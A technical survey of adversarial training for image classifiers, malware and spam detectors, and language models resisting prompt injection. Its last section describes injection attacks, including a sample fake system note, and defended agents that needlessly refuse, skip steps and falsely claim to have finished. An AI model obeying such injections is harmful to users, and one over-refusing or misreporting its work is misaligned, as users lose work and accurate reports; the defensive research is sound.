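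Raising β generally lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, raises robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β at 3, then fell to 70.7%. Earlier researchers had found that 5 worked best for an older network design. A developer should therefore try several values instead of copying one from a paper.

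### Extra and synthetic data

The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are enough for good ordinary accuracy but not for good robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that also work on new examples, which depends heavily on the amount of training data.

Developers can get more data from an image generator. Wu and colleagues used 50 million pictures from a diffusion model and varied their share of each training batch. With only real pictures, their network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the pictures were synthetic, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Synthetic pictures alone did almost as well. The network was a vision transformer, which needs unusually large amounts of data, so the gain may be smaller for other networks.

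The quality of the synthetic pictures matters too. RobustBench lists several versions of an older network design, WideResNet-70-16. One trained without extra data has a robust accuracy of 57.1%. A 2021 version trained with 100 million synthetic pictures has 66.1%, and a 2023 version trained with 50 million pictures from a better generator has 70.7%. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the generator may not account for the whole improvement.

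### The cost in computing and accuracy

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. A *K*-step attack adds *K* more such pairs, so adversarial training takes roughly *K* + 1 times as many passes, or eight times as many for a seven-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact count for ten-step TRADES, using the compute for one forward pass as the unit. An ordinary update takes about three units, because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. An attack step takes only two, because it needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Ten steps take 20 units, a pass on the unaltered picture takes one, and the final update on both versions of the picture takes six. The total is 27 units, nine times the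 compute for an ordinary update.

Adversarial training may still be practical for a small model. Mądry and colleagues' original seven-step training took about 83 hours, and Wong and colleagues reduced a comparable run to 69 minutes using general techniques for fast training. The finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, though developers often need a larger network.

The loss of clean accuracy lasts as long as the product is in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. Where it had a figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the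 two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

These averages include models from as early as 2018, and recent models do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, while ordinary networks of similar designs reach about 95% to 96%. However, many of the robust models learned from millions of synthetic pictures, which most of the ordinary ones did not use. The loss of accuracy from making a model robust may therefore be larger than this gap suggests, because an ordinary model might also have improved with that data. Bunzel recommends reporting an ordinary model's accuracy with every claim of robustness, and a buyer can ask a vendor for the same figure.

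The cost calculation by Raff and colleagues shows what such losses mean for a product. They assumed that a hardened model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If its robust accuracy is *R* instead, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, hardening pays off when

*c*ₐ/*c*ₙ > (1 − *p*)*z* / (*pR*)

Suppose attacks make up 1% of inputs. A classifier that loses two percentage points of clean accuracy and has a robust accuracy of 74% is worth using if a successful attack does at least 2.7 times as much harm as an ordinary error. In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, the average loss was 7.9 points and the average robust accuracy was 53%. A classifier with those averages is worth using if a successful attack does at least about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The extra cost of training would raise both thresholds.

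### Whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that in some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. Suppose one strong input feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Suppose also that each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in class +1 or −0.03 in class −1.

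A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same change is far too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. However, its accuracy on clean inputs is almost five points lower than that of the ordinary classifier.

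With these numbers, the proof implies that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because the conflict comes from the task itself, as *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) notes about the same kind of example.

Real tasks may not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proved that if examples of different classes are always far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes up to a corresponding size. The classes in the example by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, so the theorem does not apply to it. The paper argues that standard image datasets meet the condition, because turning a picture of a cat into one of a truck takes much larger changes than attackers are allowed to make. On this view, the accuracy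 lost on pictures is a failing of current training methods. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but does not provide a practical way to train one.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) offers a partial remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels many unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a robust model on these and the original examples, which keeps its answers on unaltered inputs close to the ordinary model's. On CIFAR-10, this improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training without the extra data.

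The results with synthetic data also suggest that much of the accuracy loss on pictures is avoidable, since clean and robust accuracy rose together, but they are weaker evidence about products such as spam filters. A word that is common in spam but easy for a spammer to remove is much like a weak feature in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. A filter that stops relying on such words may let through more spam from senders who never tried to evade it.

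### The best results and the limits of scale

The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have improved for attacks limited to 8/255. The last row comes from Wu and colleagues' own test with AutoAttack, and the others come from RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
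| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million synthetic pictures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues led the April table, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a June paper, still lists it first. The second-placed model had seemed better, scoring 75.3% under the standard attacks, until a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1%. Wu and colleagues published their higher result in 2025, but the April table did not include it.

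CIFAR-100 is much harder. The leader on RobustBench had 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy, while Wu and colleagues report 82.5% and 44.1%. Even the best classifiers fail on more than half of the pictures in CIFAR-100 and a quarter of those in the other small benchmark, although the attacker can make only slight changes.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more computing power would close the gap. They ran 238 training runs, with networks of 6 million to 316 million weights and datasets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. In one of these, called scaling laws, the loss has the form

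*A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ + *C*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants set by the fit. The constants *B* and *C* depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *C* remains.

The formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network less than a third of the size on more pictures, and gained almost one percentage point of robust accuracy. They then used more computing power to train their record-setting classifier.

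The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best classifier took somewhat more than 10²¹. The estimate assumes the training methods and network designs they studied, so better ones could lower it. Wu and colleagues got an improvement from a different design, but it was little more than one percentage point.

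Part of the predicted ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best classifier got wrong. They could not reliably identify 727 of these, which the team judged invalid. In some, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition, and in others it had drawn a convincing picture of something else. If people would get all the remaining pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Only three researchers judged the pictures, and the benchmark was their own, but the finding is a reason to choose the limit on an attack's changes carefully. A change of 8/255 can be large enough to alter the correct answer, and training then teaches the model to give the wrong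 one.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

A classifier that withstands one kind of change may fail under another. Researchers often use an ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could stay within it while changing a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the 8/255 limit permits. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit. Each limit permits some changes that the other excludes, so training for one leaves some of the other's attacks uncovered.

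Many realistic changes break both limits. Shifting all the colours in a photograph greatly alters most pixel values, but a person still recognises the object. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which changes to hue and saturation reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to below the 10% expected from random guessing.

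*Auto-ART* (2026) presents a tool that attacks a model under three kinds of limit on the perturbation, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Its experiments covered ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and it concludes that testing under several limits reveals worst-case failures that testing under one would miss. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier will handle stickers, rotations or altered colours.

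A developer can include several kinds of change in *S*, attack each training example with all of them, and train on the most damaging result. Each added kind takes more computation, and the training covers only the kinds the developer thought to include. It also requires a program to generate each kind of change automatically. This is fairly easy for pictures, but an altered program file must still run, and an altered email must still make sense to its reader.

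## Hardening malware, spam and fraud detectors

Malware authors, spammers and fraudsters are in one way less free than someone altering a picture, because the changed program, email or transaction must still do its job. But altered malware need not resemble the original, as Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train your Antivirus*. There is no natural limit like the 8/255 used for images, so a malware author can make a file much larger if that helps it evade detection.

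### Numeric inputs and real objects

Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space, and the set of real files, emails or transactions the problem space. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the numbers in a feature list directly, so it may produce a list that no real object could have.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from botnet detection, which looks for traffic from hijacked computers. The input features may include the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. If a computer makes 20 connections of 500 bytes each, the total must be 10,000. PGD might lower the total to 9,000 without changing the other two features, but no real traffic could have that combination of values.

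Changes to a real object also have side effects. A card thief who splits a $900 purchase into ten of $90 makes each amount less suspicious but raises the number of purchases that day, which a fraud detector may also count.

Developers can therefore train on altered numbers or on altered objects that still work, which take more time and effort to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to make a malware example with PGD and 45 seconds with AIMED, an attack that edits a real Windows program and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Someone also has to write and maintain the software that makes such edits.

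### When cheap training works

Dyrmishi and colleagues used both kinds of example to harden classifiers for three tasks, then attacked the classifiers with realistic methods. The table shows their robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
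| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For tweets, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack kept related numbers consistent with each other. Adding more unrealistic examples did not close the gaps in robustness. The malware detector was no more robust with 6,000 of them than with 1,500.

Results differed between tasks depending on whether the low-compute attack moved inputs in the same direction as the realistic one. In the botnet data, both attacks relied mainly on the same input feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. In the malware data, they changed different features, and the realistic attack made far larger changes. Before committing to either method, a team can check this by hardening a detector with the low-compute attack and testing it on a small batch of altered objects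 that still work.

The botnet result is the nearest guide to payment fraud, which none of the three tasks covered. Fraud detectors also use columns of related numbers, but the result is only a weak guide because fraudsters face different constraints.

### Training on programs that still run

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this method on malware detectors. The test used 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The first of three attacks replaced instructions with equivalent ones, the second moved blocks of instructions and filled the gaps with code that does nothing, and the third appended bytes to the end of the file.

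One pass through the training data would have taken 31 years at the original speed of the instruction-replacement attack. Lucas and colleagues reduced training to between one and ten days by stopping each attack after a few rounds, fixing slow code and spreading the work over more than 140 parallel processes. They then attacked each detector with 100 malicious files, allowing up to 200 rounds per file.

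Training on all three attacks together reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 14% for moved instructions, from 84% to 21% for appended bytes and from 26% to 13% for replaced instructions. Weak attacks were enough for training, since a detector trained on files that had grown by 1% also resisted files that had grown by 5%. Training on randomly moved instructions lowered the ASR only from 90% to 78%, while training on edits chosen to evade the detector lowered it to 13%.

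A year later, much of the same team described a faster method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024). They overwrote parts of each file with evasive bytes without checking whether the program still ran. An earlier version had scattered the bytes through the file and worked poorly. The new version grouped them into one to five blocks, as real attacks do. The table gives the ASR of the most successful attack on each detector. It also gives the detection rate, which is the share of unaltered malware the detector catches when it flags 0.1% of harmless files.

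| Training examples | Highest ASR | Detection rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 99% | 96% | – |
| Working files, replaced instructions only | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Working files, all three attacks | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Broken files, scattered bytes | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| Broken files, blocks of bytes | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. The last row shows the best of 375 versions, which the researchers picked using the same 100 files, and its computing time excludes the other 374. The researchers also hid random parts of the input during training to stop the network relying on a few bytes, so the altered files may not account for all of the gain. Even so, the result is consistent with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that training examples need not be working programs if they change the input in ways that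 resemble real attacks.

### Attacks that the training left out

Hardening a malware detector against changes to its numerical inputs can fail completely against changes to the program file. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and adapts to new malware every month. They attacked it with PGD, which alters the pixels, and with MalGuise, which edits the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code.

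| Training | ASR of PGD (limit 2/255) | ASR of MalGuise | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD on old and recent data | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Testing only with PGD would make the PGD-trained detector look excellent, but it is no better than the original detector against altered programs. The detector in the last row fails every PGD test, but this matters less in a product because attackers submit files and cannot set each pixel independently.

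Training a detector only on changes an attacker could feasibly make can protect it very well against those changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a model that reads reports of what a program did when it ran in an isolated environment. A well-known commercial antivirus uses this type of model. They listed the changes an attacker could make to the program's behaviour, trained a second model to find combinations that evaded detection, and added those combinations to the training data. After several rounds, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%.

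However, attackers can learn techniques that are not on the defender's list. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven types of Android malware detector. Their attack copies fragments of code from harmless apps into malware, which adds innocent-looking features and leaves the malicious code intact. They hardened the detectors using half of the available fragments. The average attack success rate was 8.7% when the attacker had the same half and 91.3% when the attacker had all the fragments.

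Variety in the training attacks also mattered. With the full set of fragments, some detectors were trained on attacks from a model that was still learning and therefore tried many combinations. These detectors had an average ASR of 9.9% against that kind of attack. Detectors trained on a simpler attack that always picked the most effective fragment had an ASR of 62.4%. A vendor should therefore be able to name the changes its training covered and report a test with changes it deliberately left out of training.

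### The false-positive limit

An antivirus product that blocks harmless programs soon loses its customers, so developers choose a false-positive rate first and then set the detection threshold to meet it. Researchers often use a rate of 0.1% for malware detectors. Overall accuracy can hide the effect of this limit. The original MalConv network classified 98.5% of test files correctly, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it missed 3.9% of ordinary malware. After training on all three attacks, it missed 8.8%.

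Hardening can make attacks easier if it leaves the detector less able to tell harmless files from malicious ones. When more harmless files receive high scores, the developer has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and an attacker can then evade detection with a smaller drop in score. Lucas and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they trained on files with larger amounts of appended data. The detection rate fell from 96% to 17%, and the appending attack succeeded more often.

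Li and colleagues found a similar drawback when they added altered versions of old malware to the training data. The attack success rate of MalGuise fell slightly, from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detection rate fell from 70.0% to 31.3%. Anyone who claims to have hardened a detector should therefore report its detection rate before and after training, at the same false-positive rate.

### Two evasions of commercial products

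In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber got malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, by appending harmless text from a video game. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered malicious programs. The attack didn't require gradients or changes to the malicious code.

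BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that this was not a universal bypass and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. But the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the technique worked about half the time in Cylance's own tests. The company released a fix within days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few input features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, a testing organisation, to examine the new version, as described in BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019).

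The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text from working, but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection. It advised customers to keep other layers of protection, and developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

The early spam studies that Tekeste and colleagues describe already included "good word" attacks, which added words typical of legitimate mail. Such padding works only if the detector counts harmless content in an item's favour. One remedy is a monotonic detector, whose score can rise but never fall when someone adds content. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one working on suitable features, and argues that developers should therefore fix the problem in the features. However, a monotonic detector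 cannot use harmless content to clear a file.

In the other case from 2019, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter. They trained it on the scores that the product wrote into the headers of the emails it processed. According to the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, an attacker could use the copy to write malicious emails that score well. Removing the scores from anything an outsider can read would close this leak, whereas more adversarial training would not. An attacker could still learn something from which messages arrive.

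### What vendors have measured

ReversingLabs, which sells malware-analysis software, says it hardened its model by altering input features instead of files, because edited Windows programs easily break. During training, it randomly changed features of the file header and added indicators that normally appear only in harmless files. It then applied up to ten random changes of the same kinds to each of millions of test samples, and almost none of the hardened model's verdicts changed. The company reports no loss of performance on unaltered samples.

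Adding harmless indicators resembles the attack on Cylance, so the training probably helps against simple padding. But the test used random changes like those in the training data, and it did not include altered files or an attacker who chose the most damaging changes. In the experiments on raw bytes, training on random changes gave little protection against attacks aimed at the detector, so the test result is not evidence that the product would withstand such an attack.

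In 2023, Google reported a different kind of measurement for RETVec, a text encoder in Gmail's spam filter. The encoder turns words into numbers for the classifier to process. Google trained it to give similar numbers to a word and its misspelled or disguised forms, so that spammers gain less by swapping characters. Compared with the previous encoder, RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38% and lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4%. These figures matter most to Gmail's users, but they do not measure attack success rate or show how the filter would perform against a spammer who designed messages to defeat the encoder.

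### Drift in ordinary data

Detectors also get worse when nobody is attacking them, because both harmless and malicious inputs change over time, which researchers call drift. In the data that Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of the malware families seen each month had not appeared the month before. Drift and attacks overlap, since malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection, but the two problems need different remedies. Retraining on recent samples corrects for drift, while adversarial training prepares a detector for changes meant to evade it.

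McFadden and colleagues compared the two over three years of Android apps. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The maximum score is 100. Each monthly retraining used 400 newly labelled apps.

| Treatment | Average F1 score | Average ASR (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8 | 98.2% |
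| Adversarial training once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining that includes new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining gradually undid the hardening (fourth row). A vendor that hardened its model once and has updated it every month since may have lost much of the protection it first measured. Adding new attacks to each update preserved nearly all of the protection and barely lowered the F1 score.

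The lowest ASRs in this table are optimistic, because the attacker learned its method on the original detector and never adapted it to the hardened one. When McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker against detectors that had been hardened once, the average ASR was 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the attacker trained on the original detector.

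## Training a language model to ignore injected instructions

A malware detector's job ends when it blocks a malicious file, but an assistant that reads a malicious email must still complete the user's task. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant should write one that includes anything useful in the malicious email, and ignore the instruction hidden there.

### Why refusing is not enough

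In a jailbreak, the user's request is harmful, so the model can refuse it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that refusing does not work for indirect prompt injection, where the user's request is harmless and the agent needs the data around the injection to complete it. An agent that halts stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished, so anyone able to send an email could disable the assistant. Researchers therefore also report utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task.

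Too much caution also makes models less useful when nobody is attacking. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and household tasks in which the agent must decide its next step from what it finds. Both models resisted all of the benchmark's prewritten attacks. Without attacks, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the 60 tasks and Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0%. After inspecting the failures, Chen and colleagues attributed much of the gap to needless refusals.

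Most of the training methods below teach a model to respond as if the injected text were absent, which is not always what the user wants. If the user asks the assistant to translate a malicious email, it should translate the injected instruction without obeying it. Chen and colleagues did not train for that case.

### A separate role for untrusted text

A model can learn to treat data differently from instructions only if it can tell which is which. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries, in which a program called a front-end puts the developer's or user's instruction in one part of the input and outside data in another, separated by reserved markers. The front-end also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge a boundary. Later methods give untrusted data its own message role, a label like those that distinguish a user's messages from the model's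 replies.

The markers alone do not stop the model from following instructions in the data, so StruQ also trains it. Developers take ordinary examples that pair an instruction with data, insert a second instruction into the data in some of them, and keep the response to the original instruction as the correct answer. They then use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make each token of the correct answer more likely. This is the simplest form of adversarial training, in which the attacks are written in advance.

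*StruQ* reports that its models resisted a wide range of handwritten injections with little loss of usefulness. Training also made them more resistant to attacks optimised by a program, but this protection was less complete. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning shows the model only good responses, so the loss does not directly penalise responses that obey the attacker.

### Training on pairs of responses

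*SecAlign* (2024) added the missing examples of bad responses. Each training example pairs an input containing an injected instruction with two responses, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the attacker's. Training makes the model prefer the first. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, as StruQ had, and did the same for GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens.

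*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) changed how developers build the pairs of secure and insecure responses. It places the injection at the beginning or end of the data at random, so that the model cannot learn to ignore text by its position alone. The original, undefended model writes the secure response from the user's instruction with clean data, and the insecure response from the attacker's instruction alone. Because both responses are in the model's own style, training changes less of its other behaviour. The trained model needs no extra computation in use.

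The table summarises one training pair from Chen and colleagues' dataset.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | Write a program that finds all the prime numbers in a given range |
| Clean data | The range is from 4 to 20 |
| Injected data | The same range, followed by a repeat of the request and a fake system note that demands an anagram of "fire" as a "validation step" |
| Secure response | A Python program |
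| Insecure response | The anagram "rife" |

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log [ π(*s* | *x*′) / π₀(*s* | *x*′) ] − β log [ π(*u* | *x*′) / π₀(*u* | *x*′) ] )

- *x*′ is the injected input, *s* is the secure response and *u* is the insecure one.
- π(*s* | *x*′) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole secure response after reading the injected input.
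- π₀ is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy of the original.
- The first logarithm is positive if training has made the secure response more likely than it was originally. The second does the same for the insecure response.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. Chen and colleagues used 0.1.
- σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

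The expression inside σ is the margin. As the secure response becomes more likely and the insecure one less likely, the margin grows and the loss falls towards zero. Once the margin is large, further training on that pair has almost no effect.

### How SecPO changes the reference

Adaptive attackers have broken Meta-SecAlign in more than 95% of cases. Chen and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the reference model. In theory, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for secure responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's usefulness, but DPO measures it on injected inputs, where the undefended reference model often obeys the attacker. The penalty therefore pulls the model back towards the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

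A better reference model would behave like the original on clean inputs and ignore injected instructions. Nobody has such a model, but its output is easy to calculate during training. On an injected input, it would give each response the same probability as the original model gives it on the clean version, which the developer has because they made the injected input from it. Secure preference optimisation (SecPO) therefore replaces π₀(*s* | *x*′) and π₀(*u* | *x*′) with π₀(*s* | *x*) and π₀(*u* | *x*), where *x* is the clean input, and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

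In the example, DPO uses the probability that the original model would answer "rife" after reading the fake system note. SecPO uses the probability that it would give that answer when the data contained only the range, and this probability is extremely low. The made-up figures below show why the difference matters. They are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a more likely response.

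| Model and input | Secure response | Insecure response |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, injected input | −60 | −20 |
| Original model, clean input | −20 | −100 |
| Model partway through training, injected input | −20 | −60 |

With β at 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (−20 + 60) − 0.1 × (−60 + 20) = 8, and the SecPO margin is 0.1 × (−20 + 20) − 0.1 × (−60 + 100) = −4. For any pair, both losses push the weights in the same direction, but the size of the push is proportional to σ(−margin), which is about 0.0003 for DPO and 0.98 for SecPO. DPO has almost stopped training on this pair because the model is already much better than the original was under attack. SecPO continues because the insecure response is still far more likely than it would be with no injection.

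SecPO thus concentrates on the pairs where the injection most changed the original model's preference, which a higher learning rate for DPO would not do. On the same data, DPO reduced the average log-probability of the insecure responses to about −400, and SecPO to about −700. The proof linking the loss to the ideal reference assumes that preferences follow a certain statistical model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed pairs may not satisfy this assumption, so the main evidence for SecPO is its test results.

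### SecPO's results

Chen and colleagues changed the training attacks as well as the loss. Meta-SecAlign inserts simple, prewritten injections. For SecPO, an attacking model rewrote each injection over 240 attempts against the current version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained. The researchers then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The training data contained 19,157 pairs of ordinary text tasks and no examples of agents using tools.

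The tests used three attack methods that were not part of the training. Two search for better wording over up to 800 attempts per case. The third, PISmith, trains a new attacking model against each defended model and then gets 10 attempts per case. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) on 1,024 text tasks from the SEP benchmark.

| Model | Loss and training attacks | Genetic search (ASR@800) | Tree search (ASR@800) | PISmith (ASR@10) |
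|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama | DPO, simple attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama | DPO, optimised attacks | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama | SecPO, optimised attacks | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Qwen | DPO, simple attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | DPO, optimised attacks | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
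| Qwen | SecPO, optimised attacks | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped, but their relative contributions varied with the model and the test. Against genetic search on Llama, the optimised training attacks lowered the ASR by 59.9 percentage points, and the new loss lowered it by a further 16.9. On Qwen, the reductions were 32.8 and 47.6 points, perhaps because the injections had been optimised against Llama. Against PISmith on Qwen, nearly all the improvement came from the training attacks. Across all six comparisons, the new loss reduced the remaining ASR by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

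These tests always added the optimised attacks first, so they do not show how SecPO would perform against adaptive attackers after training on simple injections. Against AgentDyn's prewritten attacks, the new loss alone reduced Qwen's attack success rate from 4.8% to 1.1%.

The result most relevant to a mail assistant comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, chat, travel and bank accounts. Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, again with up to 800 attempts each. The ASR@800 was 81.3% for undefended Qwen, 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% for SecPO with optimised attacks. Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection here, although its ASR against the benchmark's prewritten attacks was only 2.2%, compared with 26.9% for the undefended model. An attacker who can practise on a separate account, as the mail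 assistant's threat model assumes, could make hundreds of attempts.

The 8.8% success rate is seven successful attacks out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. Nobody ran this test on a model with only one of the two changes, so a vendor cannot cite the fall from 78.8% to 8.8% as the effect of the SecPO loss alone.

On most measures, the model was as useful after training as before. Its average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% before, and it completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, the same as the undefended model. In one task, it found that a pair of shoes the user had bought was rated below 4.0, and correctly ordered a better pair within the budget. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to a product that uses reasoning.

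Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. The attacker had written in a project file that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a program that used an outdated security function. The agent did both jobs. In another benchmark, the attack succeeded in 140 cases. The agent also completed the user's task in 75 of them, so the user might notice nothing wrong. A fraudster could similarly describe a change of bank account as a step required to pay an invoice.

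### When the model ignores too much

Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also make it ignore legitimate ones. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change an account password. The website emails a verification code, and the agent has access to the inbox. The original model reads the code and finishes the task. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user has told it to complete the task without help. In other examples, defended models skip a required step and then claim to have finished.

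Dhouib and colleagues describe 11 such tasks on two models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The original models completed all of them. Versions trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which the paper calls SecAlign++, did not complete six, and versions trained with supervised fine-tuning completed none. The researchers chose or designed these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts do not measure how common it is.

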